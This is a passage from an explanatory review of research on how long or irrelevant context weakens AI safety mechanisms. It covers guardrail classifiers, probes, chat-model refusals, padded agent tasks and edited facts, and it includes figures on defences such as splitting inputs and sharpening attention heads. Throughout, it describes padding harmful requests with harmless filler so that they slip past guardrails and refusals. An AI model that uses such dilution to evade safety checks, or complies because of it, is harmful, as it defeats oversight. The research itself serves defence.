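LongGuard, by Chen and colleagues, is the most thorough test of dilution in a safety mechanism. The guardrails it tested were all language models fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe. The researchers took short labelled samples from 17 existing safety benchmarks and padded each with English Wikipedia text to a total of between 250 and 32,000 words. They placed the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep the filler harmless, they first ran a set of guardrails over the Wikipedia passages and discarded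 any that at least one guardrail flagged.

They tested 15 guardrails, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. Detection of unsafe text fell by 50.1 points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. These five show the range:

| Guardrail | Unsafe text caught, 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words | Safe text passed, 250 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
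| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |

Recognition of safe text changed by only 1.3 points on average. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fall, but the rows of their table average to a rise. This small change does not show that the guardrails could still tell safe text from unsafe. At 32,000 words, ShieldGemma passed all the safe text because it passed everything. Eleven of the 15 guardrails passed more safe text on long inputs than on short ones. The other four often produced output that the researchers could not parse as a label and so counted as wrong. WildGuard did this on 40% of the longest inputs.

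The dilution view predicts a drift towards "safe". As the unsafe passage receives less attention, the guardrail's answer should approach the one it would give for the Wikipedia text alone.

### Filling the space with copies

Longer inputs might cause failures even without dilution, for example because the model was rarely trained on text at such distant positions. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs of the same length but filled them with repeated copies of the unsafe text, which kept the unsafe share at 100%.

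Detection fell 17.9 points with the copies, from 85.4% to 67.5%, and 50.9 points with neutral filler, from 76.0% to 25.1%. Added length therefore lowers detection somewhat even without dilution, but most of the loss appears only when the added text is neutral.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of dilution, because the copies also put unsafe text at the start and end of every input, where guardrails detect it best. In 16,000-word prompts, detection was 30.9 points higher when the unsafe text was at either end than when it was further in. In 250-word prompts, the difference was 6.7 points.

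Copies of the unsafe text also keep the input closer to the training data than filler does. An input made up entirely of unsafe text resembles a typical training example, only longer, whereas a harmful sentence in the middle of an encyclopedia article does not. If guardrails learned to recognise only inputs that are unsafe throughout, copies would impair them less than filler would, even if attention played no part.

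The type of filler mattered less than Jang and colleagues' experiment with Hindi text might suggest. In a follow-up with six guardrails, detection fell by 41.3 points with chat conversations as filler, 34.7 with computer code and 33.0 with Chinese Wikipedia, so the foreign script did the least damage. Wikipedia passages on a subject close to the unsafe text lowered detection by 1.7 to 4.5 points less than random passages did, depending on length. Under the simplest form of dilution, related text should do more damage because it should attract more attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guardrail's sense of risk active, but they did not test this.

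### From attention to the decision

For six of the guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured the total attention that the last token of the input, where the guardrail chooses its label, gave to the unsafe text, averaged over all heads and layers. Between 250 and 32,000 words, this fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, while attention to the filler rose. With copies in place of filler, attention to the unsafe text was higher at 32,000 words than at 250.

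The margin is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", and a guardrail answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. As filler accumulated, the average margin on unsafe samples shrank in all six models, and in several of them the margins of many samples fell below zero. With copies instead of filler, most margins held steady or rose slightly.

Attention, margin and detection all decline with length, which alone could make them correlate. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing the effect of a third, here the logarithm of length. They found 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection.

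These figures rest on 48 data points, from six models at eight lengths each, and the eight points from one model are hardly independent. Subtracting the effect of length also does not remove the differences between models. If one guardrail's attention to unsafe text were higher at every length, and it caught more of that text for an unrelated reason, the correlations would rise even if lost attention did not cause missed detections.

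Experiments that hide part of the input are better evidence. On inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails caught 47.8% of the unsafe samples. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler from attention and left only the unsafe text and the fixed parts of the prompt, detection rose to 70.2%. When they hid the unsafe text and left the same amount of filler visible, it fell to 24.0%. Because the guardrails flagged that many inputs without any visible unsafe text, 24.0% is a better baseline than zero. The unsafe text raised detection 46.2 points above that baseline when the filler was hidden, but only 23.8 points, about half as much, in the full input.

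Hiding the filler would also help if the input-region view were right, because it makes the input look ordinary again. Chen and colleagues avoided this objection in a second experiment, in which they left the filler visible and only multiplied the attention that a selected 5% of heads gave to the unsafe text. Detection rose by 1.5 points when they doubled this attention, 3.8 when they quadrupled it and 6.4 when they multiplied it by eight. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered detection by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

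So attention to the unsafe text affects the decision, and some heads matter more than others. But 6.4 points is little more than a quarter of what hiding the filler restored. The other 95% of heads may account for the rest, or filler may cause some of the damage in another way, such as by changing the hidden states of the unsafe tokens.

### Why the measured fall is smaller than the example

In the worked example, the request's share of attention falls 57-fold when the filler grows 160-fold. In the guardrails, the share fell at most fivefold when the total input grew 128-fold. The example leaves out at least two features of real attention heads.

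Some heads separate relevant text from filler by much more than 2. These heads supply much of the attention that the unsafe text gets, so they dominate the average. Many heads also give most of their attention to the first token, which usually carries no meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Llama Guard 3 comes from, give that token at least 80% of their attention on average. They argue that this stops the model from blending its tokens' information too much.

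Either feature alone makes a large difference to the example:

| Head | Request's share, 200 filler tokens | 32,000 filler tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request scores 2 | 65% | 1.1% | 57-fold |
| Request scores 6 | 99% | 39% | 2.6-fold |
| Request scores 2, first token scores 9.2 | 3.5% | 0.87% | 4.0-fold |

In the last row, the first token already gets most of the attention when the prompt is short, so much of the attention the filler gets comes from that token rather than from the request. The scores of 6 and 9.2 are illustrative. Real filler tokens don't all score the same, and heads that attend mainly to nearby text may give most of them almost no weight.

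Attention fell only threefold to fivefold, yet detection collapsed. Dilution alone could explain this if many decisions were close to begin with, but it may be only part of the cause.

### What fine-tuning did to the heads

To choose their 5% of heads, Chen and colleagues divided each head's attention per token on the unsafe text by its attention per token on the filler, then kept the heads that ranked highest across all eight lengths. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers.

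They then ran the same inputs through the general-purpose models that developers had trained to make the guardrails. At 32,000 words, ranking the heads by attention to the unsafe text gave a similar order for both models in each pair, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.96. But the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of that attention in the guardrails than in the general models. The average top head in the guardrails also gave the unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as its counterpart in the general model.

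Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened heads that already picked out such text and built no new ones. That fits the ranking as a whole, but the two models' leading heads match less closely. The Jaccard overlap between those two sets, which would be 1 if they were identical, was only 0.09 to 0.47. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which existing heads rank highest as well as how strongly they respond.

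The finding suggests why guardrails remain open to dilution. If safety training works by turning up heads that the model already had, those heads still divide their attention with a softmax. In five of the six guardrails, attention to the unsafe text also fell more steeply with length than it did in the general model, since the strengthened heads had more to lose. (The general models don't produce safe and unsafe labels, so there is no baseline from which to calculate a retained effect.)

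### Splitting the input and sharpening the heads

Developers can fine-tune a model to withstand dilution, but Chen and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the weights alone.

Splitting cuts the input into windows of 64 to 512 words and runs the guardrail on each one. If the guardrail flags any window, the whole input counts as unsafe. No window contains much filler, so the unsafe text keeps a large share of the attention in its own window.

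Sharpening divides the selected heads' attention scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the worked example with 32,000 filler tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises the request's score from 2 to 4 and its share of attention from 1.1% to 7.9%, while a temperature of 0.3 raises the share to 55%. Sharpening works without anyone knowing where the unsafe text is, provided the head already scores that text above the filler.

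Chen and colleagues used one part of their data to choose settings for each input length, separately for prompts and replies. They tested on the rest and on four other benchmarks. The F1 score in the table combines the share of unsafe text caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Average of six guardrails | Unchanged | Splitting | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on LongGuard's own test | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
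| Average score on five benchmarks | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| False alarms on safe text, own test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,000 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Splitting helped most where the damage was greatest, raising F1 from 40.2 to 79.4 at 32,000 words. The gains also varied between guardrails. Splitting added 40 points to NemotronGuard V3's average score and nothing to PolyGuard's. About 3 of the 21.8 points that splitting added overall come from a single result, in which one guardrail went from 10.6% to 100% on a benchmark where most of its original outputs had been unreadable.

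Splitting brings gains but also more false alarms, because each window is another chance for one. A document of 32,000 words contains 512 windows of 64 words. If a guardrail wrongly flagged only 0.3% of windows, and its errors were independent, it would flag 79% of safe documents of that length. The measured rate with windows of this size was 75.5%, so the chosen settings use larger windows on long inputs.

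Too much sharpening can also hurt performance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that a lower temperature makes attention more sensitive to noise in the scores and can lock it onto a distractor that happens to score highest. The LongGuard results fit this, since sharpening 10% of the heads with a temperature of 0.1 lowered F1 on the shortest inputs from 82.7 to 79.0.

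Sharpening is stronger evidence about the cause than splitting. Splitting turns a long, mixed input into short ones like the training data, so it should work under either view. Sharpening changes only how some heads divide their attention, not the input, yet it recovered more than half as much as splitting did.

### Probes that read hidden states

Dilution is easier to see in a simpler mechanism, the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens into one score. One version weighted the tokens equally, and another used a softmax to weight them. Both were trained only on short prompts.

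The softmax probe missed 10.0% of short attack prompts, but 87.9% of attacks when the request came with large amounts of ordinary code. The averaging probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues then changed the softmax probe to score every run of ten tokens separately and keep the highest score, so that harmless code elsewhere could not lower the result. This probe missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, though it had never trained on a long prompt. Taking a maximum has the same weakness as splitting, and one variant flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

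That strongly supports dilution, but another result from the same experiments complicates it. Kramár and colleagues also trained the ordinary softmax probe on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much, and its miss rate fell to 1.3%. They changed only the training data, as the input-region view would suggest, and not how the probe combined tokens. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) reports that two similar remedies helped a guard that compares hidden states with stored examples. One was adding a separate set of long examples, and the other was sampling the hidden states every 256 tokens.

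The two views can both be true here. On short prompts a score gap of 2 is enough, so training on them doesn't push a head or a probe to learn a gap of 7. The mechanism would then fail through dilution once the input is longer than anything in its training data.

### Whether chat models fail in the same way

The guardrails in the LongGuard study are single-purpose models, most with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Refusal in a large chat model may hold up better. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) included a control condition in which a harmful request appeared word for word inside a long context, followed by a neutral question. On average, fifteen chat models responded safely in 100% of cases with no added context, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Nearly all stayed above 90%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 72%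 and then 55%.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that in at least one reasoning model, as harmless reasoning grows longer, attention to a harmful request falls relative to attention to the harmless part of the same prompt. The attention scores themselves must have changed, because dilution alone would shrink both shares within a head by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. The longer text must therefore have altered the hidden states from which the model computes those scores.

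## The view that long context impairs the whole model, safety included

Long prompts may make a model worse at most things, including refusing harmful requests. This is a simpler explanation than limited input regions or attention dilution, which are both reasons why a safety mechanism in particular might fail. On this view, a model that handles a 200,000-token prompt poorly makes mistakes of every kind, and more refusal training wouldn't fix the cause.

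There is plenty of evidence that long prompts impair models' general abilities. Rodionov and colleagues cite studies in which models got worse at finding facts in long documents, learning from examples in the prompt and reasoning in several steps. They also cite an experiment by Yufeng Du and colleagues in which performance fell with length even though the models could retrieve the relevant text perfectly. Performance still fell when the models could attend only to the relevant tokens. Dilution can't explain that drop, because tokens that a model can't attend to take no attention from the others.

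This view predicts that refusal and ordinary ability will decline together and at similar rates. The retained effect alone can't test that prediction. If refusal training raises a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 0 to 90%, and long context halves its performance on everything, the retained effect is 0.5 even though refusal declined no more than other abilities.

### Agents with 200,000 tokens of padding

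Hadeliya and colleagues measured both in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark whose public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. They added harmless tasks for comparison. The tools simulate real services. The researchers used a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed and a second model to judge whether it refused. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. All four models could do these tasks without padding, so any fall in the scores should come from the padding.

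The padding was of four types: random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on subjects related to the task (related distractors), and descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. It came either before or after the task. Most runs stopped at 200,000 tokens, but one with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, went up to 800,000. These are the main results, with random tokens after the task:

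| Model | Advertised context | Score on harmless tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | 80% to 40% | Fell to a third | About 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | About 80% to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell 10 points | Rose slightly, then returned to its starting level | Dipped, then jumped near the limit |
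| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested | Fell slightly from a low level | Very high throughout |

There are two figures for Grok 4 Fast because the paper's abstract and its results section disagree. The abstract gives a fall in refusals from about 80% to about 10%, while the results section describes the rate as halving, which would put it at about 40%. (The DeepSeek figures have a smaller problem. The paper describes 200,000 tokens of padding for a model whose stated limit is 128,000, so the true maximum was probably lower.)

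Whichever Grok figure is right, it doesn't show a rise in dangerous behaviour. The agent refused less often, but by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, as we would expect if long context impairs the whole model.

GPT-4.1-nano instead refused more, but its scores also fit the view. Its refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, so the share it attempted fell from about 95% to 60%. Its score on harmful tasks fell by two-thirds, so if refused tasks earned nothing, its score on those it attempted roughly halved. This is an approximation, since an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses. Its score on harmless tasks halved too. At 800,000 tokens it refused less than at 200,000, but its scores were even lower, and it did about equally badly on harmful and harmless tasks.

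DeepSeek-V3.1 lost little ability, and its refusals changed little until it neared its context limit. The GPT-5 results are less informative because its score on harmful tasks was already low and the researchers didn't test it on harmless tasks with long padding.

The type of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by Wikipedia, random tokens and other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order, probably because it refused so often that its scores had little room to vary. Its scores with all four types converged past 50,000 tokens.

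### Why padding after the task did more damage

Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast with random tokens placed before or after the task. Both models got worse faster when the random tokens came after the task. Dilution alone predicts no difference, since the task competes with the same number of random tokens either way.

The researchers suggest that distance is the reason. When padding comes first, the task is right before the agent's answer, but when padding comes last, the model has to attend back across as many as 200,000 tokens to reach the task. Many models encode positions in a way that makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and in some models certain layers can attend only a fixed number of tokens back. Training texts seldom require attention across such a large gap.

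Padding did less damage in front of the task than after it, which supports this explanation. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only padding in front can change the hidden states of the task's own tokens. If padding mainly interfered with how the agents processed the task, it should have done more damage in front. The result suggests that the agents processed the task well enough but had trouble retrieving it later.

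Another possible reason is that a prompt ending in a long stream of random tokens looks more like text to continue than a task to carry out. Repeating the comparison with fiction in place of the random tokens would help separate the two reasons, because fiction is at least ordinary text.

### What counts as a refusal

Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that refusal rate still measures safety training at these lengths. They suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals in models such as GPT-4.1-nano. For example, an agent that had lost track of its task might reply that it couldn't proceed, and a judge might count this as a refusal. The refusal rate would then rise even if the agent had become no better at recognising harm.

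The number of refusals counted also depends on which model judges them. The researchers used GPT-4.1-nano to judge refusals by three of the four models, including its own, after its decisions nearly matched GPT-4o's on a sample. But it missed many of GPT-5's refusals, which often took the form of an offer to do something harmless instead. For GPT-5, the researchers went back to GPT-4o and tightened the judge's instructions. They also accessed the models through commercial services that may add safety filters, so some refusals may have come from those filters rather than the models.

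Most agents that refused did so immediately, but a small share called at least one tool first. Long padding made these delayed refusals a larger share of all refusals, especially in Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding weakens early recognition of harm, so the agent notices the harm only after starting the task. That would be a safety problem even if the refusal rate stayed constant, because an agent can do harm before it stops. Some of the delay may instead occur because the first step of a harmful task is often an innocent search.

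### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

An agent can fail a long task for many reasons. Rodionov and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which a model solves a self-contained problem with or without irrelevant text placed before the problem. They tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on 400 olympiad mathematics questions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The irrelevant text was 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data.

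| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | Reasoning length | Accuracy, science | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% to 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% to 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% to 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% to 82.6% | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% to 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% to 57.6% | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% to 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% to 89.6% | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% to 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% to 78.0% | −31% |

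Every model reasoned for less time on both sets, and accuracy usually fell, though by much less. The largest cut in reasoning came in a different condition, where the problem followed a single unrelated problem in the same conversation. Gemini 3 Flash Preview then wrote 74% less on the science questions but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, so much of the missing reasoning was evidently unnecessary for those questions. When the researchers ran 30 mathematics problems 50 times each on two of the models, most of the accuracy loss was on medium and hard problems.

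The models didn't seem confused by the plays used as filler. In one case, Qwen3-32B noted that Coriolanus's exile had nothing to do with the geometry problem and went back to solving it. But it checked its work less when filler was present. On an easier set of mathematics problems, it reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner with filler, while the reasoning after that point shrank by 36%.

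To test whether the filler itself caused the model to stop reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished pieces of reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. Since the preceding reasoning was identical, the filler must have caused the increase. Filler also raised the model's confidence. Given the same partial solutions, all written without filler, the model chose the highest confidence rating 62.0% of the time with no filler in its context and 90.4% with 16,000 tokens of it.

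This could matter for safety if a reasoning model uses its chain of thought to decide whether to refuse. Filler that keeps it from rechecking an equation might also keep it from rechecking a suspicious request. Rodionov and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this is still a guess.

The results also only partly support the idea of general impairment. A few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, although current models can all handle prompts of that length easily. The effect depends on training too. In the Olmo 3 family of open models, filler shortened the reasoning of all three reasoning versions by 20% to 29%, but the ordinary chat version wrote 26% more. Models learn long self-checking in training, as they learn refusal, and it may weaken with filler because the training examples had none. Further training on padded problems did restore the length of the reasoning,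 but not all of the accuracy.

One experiment suggests a loss of ability as well as habit. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written with the Shakespeare in the prompt and added a sentence that made it check everything again. The extra check helped less when the plays stayed in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still there and to 71.8% when the researchers removed them, close to the 72.7% the model scored with no filler. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same pattern, but the difference was only 0.8 points.

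### Models that stay able but stop refusing

General impairment explains well why agents fail harmless tasks, and why refusal rates rise in some models and fall in others, since models can break down in different ways. It explains less well why some models stop refusing while remaining capable. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports this pattern, with refusals of harmful requests falling much faster than general capability as harmless context grew.

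Some of the failures with short filler are even harder to explain this way. Llama 3.1 8B answered most harmful requests after just 128 padding tokens, and the Hindi passage raised the accuracy of the models unlearned with ELM. A general impairment should lower accuracy or at best leave it unchanged, and it can't restore knowledge that a model had stopped showing.

A defender of the view could reply that capability tests miss a lot of damage. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost three-quarters of its reasoning on the science questions with almost no change in its score, so a stable score doesn't prove that the filler had no effect. Refusal may be a more sensitive test, particularly for requests that a model was already close to answering. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between refusal rates and easy benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the ELM result.

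A better comparison would use an ability closer to refusal. One could pad harmful requests with irrelevant text, ask the model to name the subject of each request, and separately record whether it refuses. If it names the subject correctly but complies, the filler hasn't stopped it from understanding the request and must have affected refusal more specifically. If it fails at both, general impairment is the likelier cause.

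### Long context in the 2026 system cards

The four models in the padded AgentHarm study are no longer the newest, and newer ones may cope better with long prompts. Developers describe new models' abilities and safety tests in reports called system cards. The 2026 cards cover long conversations, but their main tests of harmful requests don't measure resistance to filler.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes two main kinds of test. Single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful ones, and with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer product the figure was 99.53%. In the other tests, a second Claude model plays a user who gradually steers a conversation towards something harmful, and the tested model passes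 only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Long context has its own heading in the card, under capabilities, with a benchmark called ProgramBench. (Anthropic has since upgraded both models, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and against automated attackers that converse with it and adapt to its replies. In the second test, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It also simulates extended conversations about mental health and self-harm and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists long context among the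 capability benchmarks, next to reasoning and coding.

These conversations are arguably more realistic than 200,000 random tokens, and a model that stays safe in them has passed a demanding test. But the added text is meant to manipulate the model, so they don't test the effect of irrelevant context. A model could resist an hour of manipulation and still comply with a harmful request that follows a long, innocent document.

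Anthropic's reviewers found that in extended conversations, Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic lists this as an area for improvement. The cause could be the length of the conversation or the user's persistence. Rerunning the same conversations with the manipulative turns replaced by neutral ones of equal length would help to tell the two apart.

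## The view that related text revives what the intervention overwrote

Suppose a developer has edited a model to complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon". If a question about who develops the iPhone comes first, the model may go back to "Apple". The question is too short to dilute attention or strain the model's long-context abilities much, but it is closely related to Apple.

This view holds that the old knowledge is still in the weights, and that words associated with it bring it back. Related text should therefore weaken the intervention more than unrelated text of the same length. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, where each test has one old answer and one new one, so researchers can choose text that favours either.

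### How an editor stores a fact

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT is a locate-then-edit method, meaning it changes weights only in the layers where the model seems to recall facts. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Tim Cook", "works for" and "Apple".

The feed-forward network in each layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns a token's hidden state into a vector called the key. The second, $W_0$, multiplies the key to give the value, a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. When a model processes "Tim Cook, who works for", the key at "Cook" identifies the subject, and the value carries information about him, including his employer. Attention in later layers brings that information to the last token, where the model produces "Apple".

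To move Cook to Amazon, MEMIT keeps the key and changes the value it retrieves. It first uses gradient descent to find a value that makes "Amazon" the likely answer, then chooses a new matrix $\hat{W}$ to minimise

$$\|\hat{W}K_E - V_E\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{W}K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2.$$

The columns of $K_E$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of $V_E$ are their new values. $K_0$ holds the keys of everything that should stay the same. The first term is small when the edited keys retrieve their new values, the second is small when the other keys still retrieve their old ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. It also averages each key over several prompts that begin with short random text, to help the edit hold in other contexts.

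The solution is the old matrix plus a correction, $\hat{W} = W_0 + \Delta$. For a single edit with key $k$ and new value $v$, let $C = \lambda K_0K_0^{T}$. A prompt with key $k'$ then receives

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k'}{1 + k^{T}C^{-1}k}\,(v - W_0k).$$

The vector in brackets is the change from the old value to the new one, and the fraction depends on how closely $k'$ matches $k$. The key depends on the subject and on whatever comes before it (*MEMIT-Merge*, 2025), so preceding text can move the key at "Cook" and shrink the correction, while $W_0$ still contributes the old information. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an edit as a patch that counters the old knowledge but leaves it intact.

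### Two ways back to the old answer

The old answer can return because the correction is smaller or because of information in the added words. Editing the value for "Tim Cook" doesn't change the value for "iPhone", which still carries information about Apple, and attention can bring that information to the last token too.

This example uses invented scores to show how the two effects combine. Suppose "Amazon" scores 6 after the edit and "Apple" scores 2. Unrelated text cuts the correction to 60% of its strength. Related text can also add 3 to the score for "Apple".

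| Text before the prompt | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated, correction at 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Related, correction at full strength | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Related, correction at 60% | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Neither effect is enough alone in this example, but together they bring the old answer back.

The results for unrelated text look much like the second row. When Yan and colleagues added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to prompts for Llama 2 7B, a normalised measure of the match between keys fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. But the success rate fell only from 99.3% to between 92% and 94% for MEMIT, and from 100% to about 90% for its predecessor, ROME, which edits one fact in one layer.

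After most edits, the new answer's probability could evidently fall somewhat before another answer overtook it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave the new answer an average probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit. The unedited model had given the original answers only 0.045.

### The CHED benchmark

Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED to test whether edits still work when related text precedes the prompt. They took 21,782 facts, each paired with an invented replacement, and searched Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, for entities one link away from the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They favoured rare words, because a word such as "English" is linked to thousands of entries and does little to identify any one of them. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each word, leading naturally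 into the test prompt without naming the subject or either answer. Another set of sentences does name them.

They made 1,000 edits with each method and scored them by their strict rule, which allows no mention of the old answer within 50 tokens. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B:

| Sentence before the prompt | Unmodified model | Edited model | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | – |
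| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 0.95 |
| Has a word related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 0.91 |
| Has a word related to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 0.84 |
| Has a word related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 0.80 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 0.51 |

The closer the added word was to the old answer, the more it reduced success. In the same experiment, success was 88.0% with words that have many Wikidata links and so are only loosely connected to the old answer. All of these sentences are short, so length can't explain the difference.

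The effect of naming the old answer is still weak evidence that the old knowledge was revived. Models tend to repeat words from their context, which is why even the unmodified model often gave the *new* answer when the sentence named it. A sentence about basketball could make "basketball" a likely answer even for a person the model has no information about.

Related words are better evidence because they don't supply the answer, but they can still steer a model toward it, though less strongly. Words related to the new answer raised the unmodified model's success to 13.0%. A cleaner test would teach a model that an invented person plays soccer and then put the sentence about FIBA, the basketball federation, before the question. If the model answered "basketball" as often as it does for Michael Jordan, the sentence would be steering it, because the model had no earlier knowledge of the invented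 person to revive.

The scoring rule also counts some replies as failures even though the model gave the new answer. One edited model placed Melilla in Europe, as intended, then mentioned that the city is in the northernmost part of Africa. The old answer was "Africa", so the rule counted the edit as a failure. Related text probably makes such mentions more common, even when the model gives the new answer first.

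Other editing methods showed the same pattern. After a sentence containing a word related to the old answer, the success rate fell from 79.1% to 57.6% for PMET and from 73.5% to 56.0% for JEEP. EMMET's rate fell only from 94.2% to 90.5%, but EMMET had ruined the model's general ability, lowering its average score on five tests from 49.9 to 7.4.

### Random sentences and the user's turn

Park and colleagues tested whether any preceding sentence would do the same damage by replacing the related word with a random one, then replacing the whole sentence with a random one. They also compared text that runs straight into the test prompt with text in a separate user's turn. For these tests they checked only the first 10 tokens of the reply, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. The figures below are for MEMIT on Llama 3 and sentences related to the old answer.

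| Added text | Runs into the prompt | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Same sentence, random word | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

In all three kinds of test, success rates were 92.4% to 94.6% when random sentences ran into the prompt. Related sentences gave lower rates each time, as the relevance view predicts.

Park and colleagues conclude that the related word causes most of the damage. This holds when the text is in the user's turn, where replacing the word recovers 11.3 of the 13.5 points between related and random sentences. When the text runs into the prompt, replacing the word recovers only 1.7 of 5.9 points. The rest of the sentence may have its own effect there, since a sentence about point guards is still about basketball without a player's name. In a separate test under the 50-token rule, the success rate was 73.2%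 with the related words alone, almost as low as the 72.7% with full sentences.

Moving the text into the user's turn lowered success by 12.6 points for related sentences and 5.0 for random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that chat training makes a model attend more to what a user writes. This could explain the larger drop for related text, but the drop for random text suggests that the change of format also matters. If the editing prompts had no turn markers, adding them should lower success somewhat under the input-region view.

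### What attention brings back

For each added sentence, Park and colleagues recorded which word received the most attention from the last token, averaged over every layer and head. In unedited Llama 3, words related to the old answer received the most attention in 62% of sentences, against 21% expected by chance. But random words did so in 41%, so relevance can't explain all of the extra attention.

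Attention alone also doesn't predict the damage. After editing with MEMIT, words related to the new answer received the most attention in 69% of sentences and words related to the old answer in 59%, yet the new-answer words did less harm. Attention dilution doesn't easily explain this, because it predicts that a word that takes more attention does more damage whatever it means. The relevance view does, since attention to "iPhone" brings back "Apple" and attention to a word related to Amazon helps the edit.

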